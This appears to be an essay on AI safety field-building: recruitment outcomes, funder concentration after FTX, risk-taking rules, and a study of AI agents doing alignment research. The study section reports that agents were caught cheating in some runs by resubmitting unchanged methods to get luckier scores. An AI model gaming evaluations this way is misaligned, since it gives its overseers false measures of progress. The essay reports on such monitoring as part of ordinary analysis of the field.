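A reader of Bergal's article argued that capacity-building has probably done much more harm than good if it includes the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, though the reader wasn't sure those should count. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that anyone who counts harms so broadly has to count benefits just as broadly. Among the benefits, he included a public record of people who worried about AI for years for altruistic reasons, and whose ideas others now use to work out what to do. He found large net harm plausible but not obvious. Bergal thought that a world without the movement would have faced the same risks with less awareness of them. She added that new recruits can hardly speed up AI much now that so much other money goes into it.

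The readers also argued about people who use safety training to get jobs building more powerful AI. One reader imagined a world with 10,000 researchers making AI more capable and 1,000 making it safer. If a programme adds 500 to each group, the ratio falls from 10:1 to 7:1, so the programme may help even though half its graduates work on capabilities. The actual share of graduates who do so seems far lower. In one analysis of MATS alumni, 49% were working on alignment or on controlling AI systems, 29% were doing alignment research independently and 1.4% were working on capabilities. MATS later reported eight alumni employed in safety for each one in capabilities.

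These counts can't settle the dispute, because the alleged harm came from a handful of founders. If 999 graduates do useful safety work and one starts a company that makes dangerous AI arrive a year sooner, the count looks excellent, but the programme may still have done harm, as Kokotajlo and Oprea's argument about outliers implies. Another reader questioned the categories, because methods that keep today's models well behaved may mainly help companies build the next ones.

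Habryka thinks it is possible to predict which kinds of recruitment will do harm, roughly by looking at where people end up. He is wary of programmes that funnel recruits into places that reward them for building stronger AI or gaining power, and favours those that put people where their main incentive is to help others understand the situation accurately. If he is right, the people running a programme should judge it by where its graduates go and what they are paid to do there, rather than by how many graduates it has.

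### One main funder

A large field can still be fragile. The FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 with money from Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, and planned to give away at least $100 million that year, much of it for work on AI and other catastrophic risks. In November, customers tried to withdraw money that the exchange did not have. The fund's staff resigned, warning that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its grants, and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. Some people had already left jobs or hired staff, relying on the promised grants. A jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud.

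In the earlier example of a thinker and two funders, losing one funder did no harm because the other could cover the whole cost. The collapse of FTX left AI safety depending even more on a single donor. According to Transformer, Coefficient Giving has committed more than $205 million to work on transformative AI since January 2024. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder. Forty organisations that all rely on the same donor are less robust than they may look, because a change of mind at that donor could threaten all of them at once.

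Dependence on one donor can narrow people's thinking as well. Transformer describes a field in which funders and researchers share offices, homes and friends, and publish largely on forums that they run themselves. This lets them move faster than they could through conferences, which take at least three months to publish a paper, a delay Hobbhahn compares to three years in any other field. But it also gives outsiders less chance to find mistakes. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, attributed a surge of interest in one kind of interpretability to the preferences of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers, and called it misguided. Some university researchers who study language models complained that newcomers to this work kept reinventing existing methods.

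Insularity also weakens the mathematical case for a wide search, which assumes that each recruit is an independent draw. Suppose a field quadruples its numbers while everyone's quality halves, with α at 1.5. If the recruits are independent, the expected best rises to 1.26 times its former level. But if everyone takes the same course and applies to the same funder, so that the field gets only 1.5 times as many independent attempts, the expected best falls to 0.66 times its former level.

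The field will probably get more money. One reader of Bergal's article expected large donations from people who became rich at Anthropic, and argued that the field would then be short of good people and projects to fund. These donations would make the field less dependent on Coefficient Giving. But the donors' wealth would come from a company whose products the field is supposed to examine, so their money would add less independence of judgment than the same amount from elsewhere.

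### When to take risks

Whether a field should gamble on unusual people and projects depends partly on how well it expects to do without them. A reader commenting on the 2018 debate proposed that a field should take risks if it expects to fall short, but not if it expects to succeed.

Another reader objected that raising the chance of survival is good however high or low it already is. In the earlier example of a field that needs a score of 100, methods that reliably add 10 points help in both cases, raising the chance of success from 2% to 16% if the average is 80 and from 98% to 99.9% if it is 120. The rule also assumes that people know whether their field's average is above or below 100. If a field thinks averages of 80 and 120 are equally likely, its chance of success is 50% with either the safe or the risky methods, so choosing the risky ones doesn't help.

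The same reader suggested a more realistic model, in which each halving of the risk is equally hard and a failed attempt can double it. Suppose a bold campaign is equally likely to halve or double the risk. A 32% risk would become 16% or 64%, for an average of 40%, so the campaign makes things worse on average. An 80% risk would become 40% or 100%, for an average of 70%, so the campaign helps on average, because the risk can't go above 100%. With these odds, the campaign lowers the average risk only if the risk is already above two-thirds.

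The rule is dangerous as personal advice because people disagree so much about the odds. The most pessimistic person in a field will see the strongest case for gambling, and may gamble on everyone's behalf, as in the unilateralist's curse. Most bets on people are much less dangerous. If a funder gives an unknown researcher two years to pursue a strange theory, failure would probably cost only the grant, so even an optimist can reasonably make many such bets. A publicity stunt that might turn governments against the whole field is more dangerous.

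### What recruits are for if AI does the research

All these arguments assume that people will keep doing most of the research. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested whether AI agents could take over some of it. The study covered ten ways in which AI models misbehave, including deception, agreeing with users' mistaken beliefs and obeying disguised requests for harmful help. For each one, five agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours reading the literature, proposing training methods and trying them on a small model. The agents could see one another's scores and code but not the test questions.

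The agents found methods that reduced all ten problems, largely without making the models less capable. On every problem, their top method also improved results on a test the agents had not been told about. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. When the agents worked towards only one test, the improvement did not generalise.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. Their ideas covered seven of the ten problems, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on each. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score, while the researchers closed 20%. A full run with five agents costs at most about $960 in model usage fees, plus chip costs, while a researcher's eight hours cost $1,200.

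The comparison favored the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers couldn't test or revise their ideas, while the agents learned from every attempt. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so luck inflated it. If all 150 had been equally good, random variation would have put the top score about two and a half standard deviations above the average. The monitors caught agents cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, for example by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. Anthropic, which hosted the research, sells the model behind the agents. The company's Alignment Science Blog post about the study has a more ambitious title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

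When Chen and colleagues gave agents a researcher's idea to start from, the agents did no better than when they chose their own direction. A field may therefore gain little from recruiting more people to think of ways to improve scores on an existing test. But people still chose the ten problems, decided what would count as success and set up the checks that caught the cheating.

The study deliberately excluded problems whose answers are hard to check, such as how to supervise a system that knows more than its supervisors. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) had used agents on that question in April, but their work on it remains much harder to check. In Wentworth's terms, agents can already do much of Bob's job but can't yet be trusted with Alice's. If his criticism of the field is right, they will mostly help it work faster on problems chosen because they are easy.

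One reader of Bergal's article guessed that perhaps half of the people who start in AI safety over the next year will never catch up with AI at research, and would therefore spend less on attracting beginners. Habryka answered that very little of the field's impact comes from research, and most comes from helping people understand the stakes and their options. Another reader worried that newcomers who can't contribute to research will struggle to find mentors. Bergal thinks recruitment is worthwhile even if time is short, because many people do useful work within a year of getting involved.

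Keeping people in the work also matters politically, because employees who refuse to do something dangerous have power only while the company needs them. Someone who checks the agents' work and has the authority to stop them may matter more than another person with ideas for experiments.

### Matching recruitment to the task

Even people who agree about talent may want different strategies because they have different tasks in mind. A researcher needs a detailed account of the problem, while a political campaign needs a message that thousands of people can remember. According to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* (2025), advocates have mostly worked from inside companies, governments and think tanks, but some have recently begun to copy the climate movement and seek broad public support. That makes sense if they need votes, but it would be a poor way to find someone to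 solve a problem in mathematics.

| Task | How contributions combine | Suitable strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a new approach to alignment | One success may be enough | Back many people with different assumptions, on long grants. Search narrowly only where past work predicts success. |
| Improving results on an agreed test | One success is enough, and checking is cheap | Use AI agents, and recruit people to design the tests and catch cheating. |
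| Routine evaluation, teaching and public campaigning | The total matters | Recruit and train widely. |
| Running a project in which every role is essential | Quality multiplies, as in the O-ring model | Keep the team small and improve the weakest role first. |
| Getting every developer to use a safeguard | The least careful developer decides the result | Spend on rules, inspection and help for the worst performers. Another star researcher adds little. |
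| Holding or advising a powerful office | One person's judgment may decide | Prepare several trustworthy candidates, and limit what any of them can do alone. |
| Funding the field | Many projects can fail together if one donor leaves | Find donors with separate sources of money and different views. |
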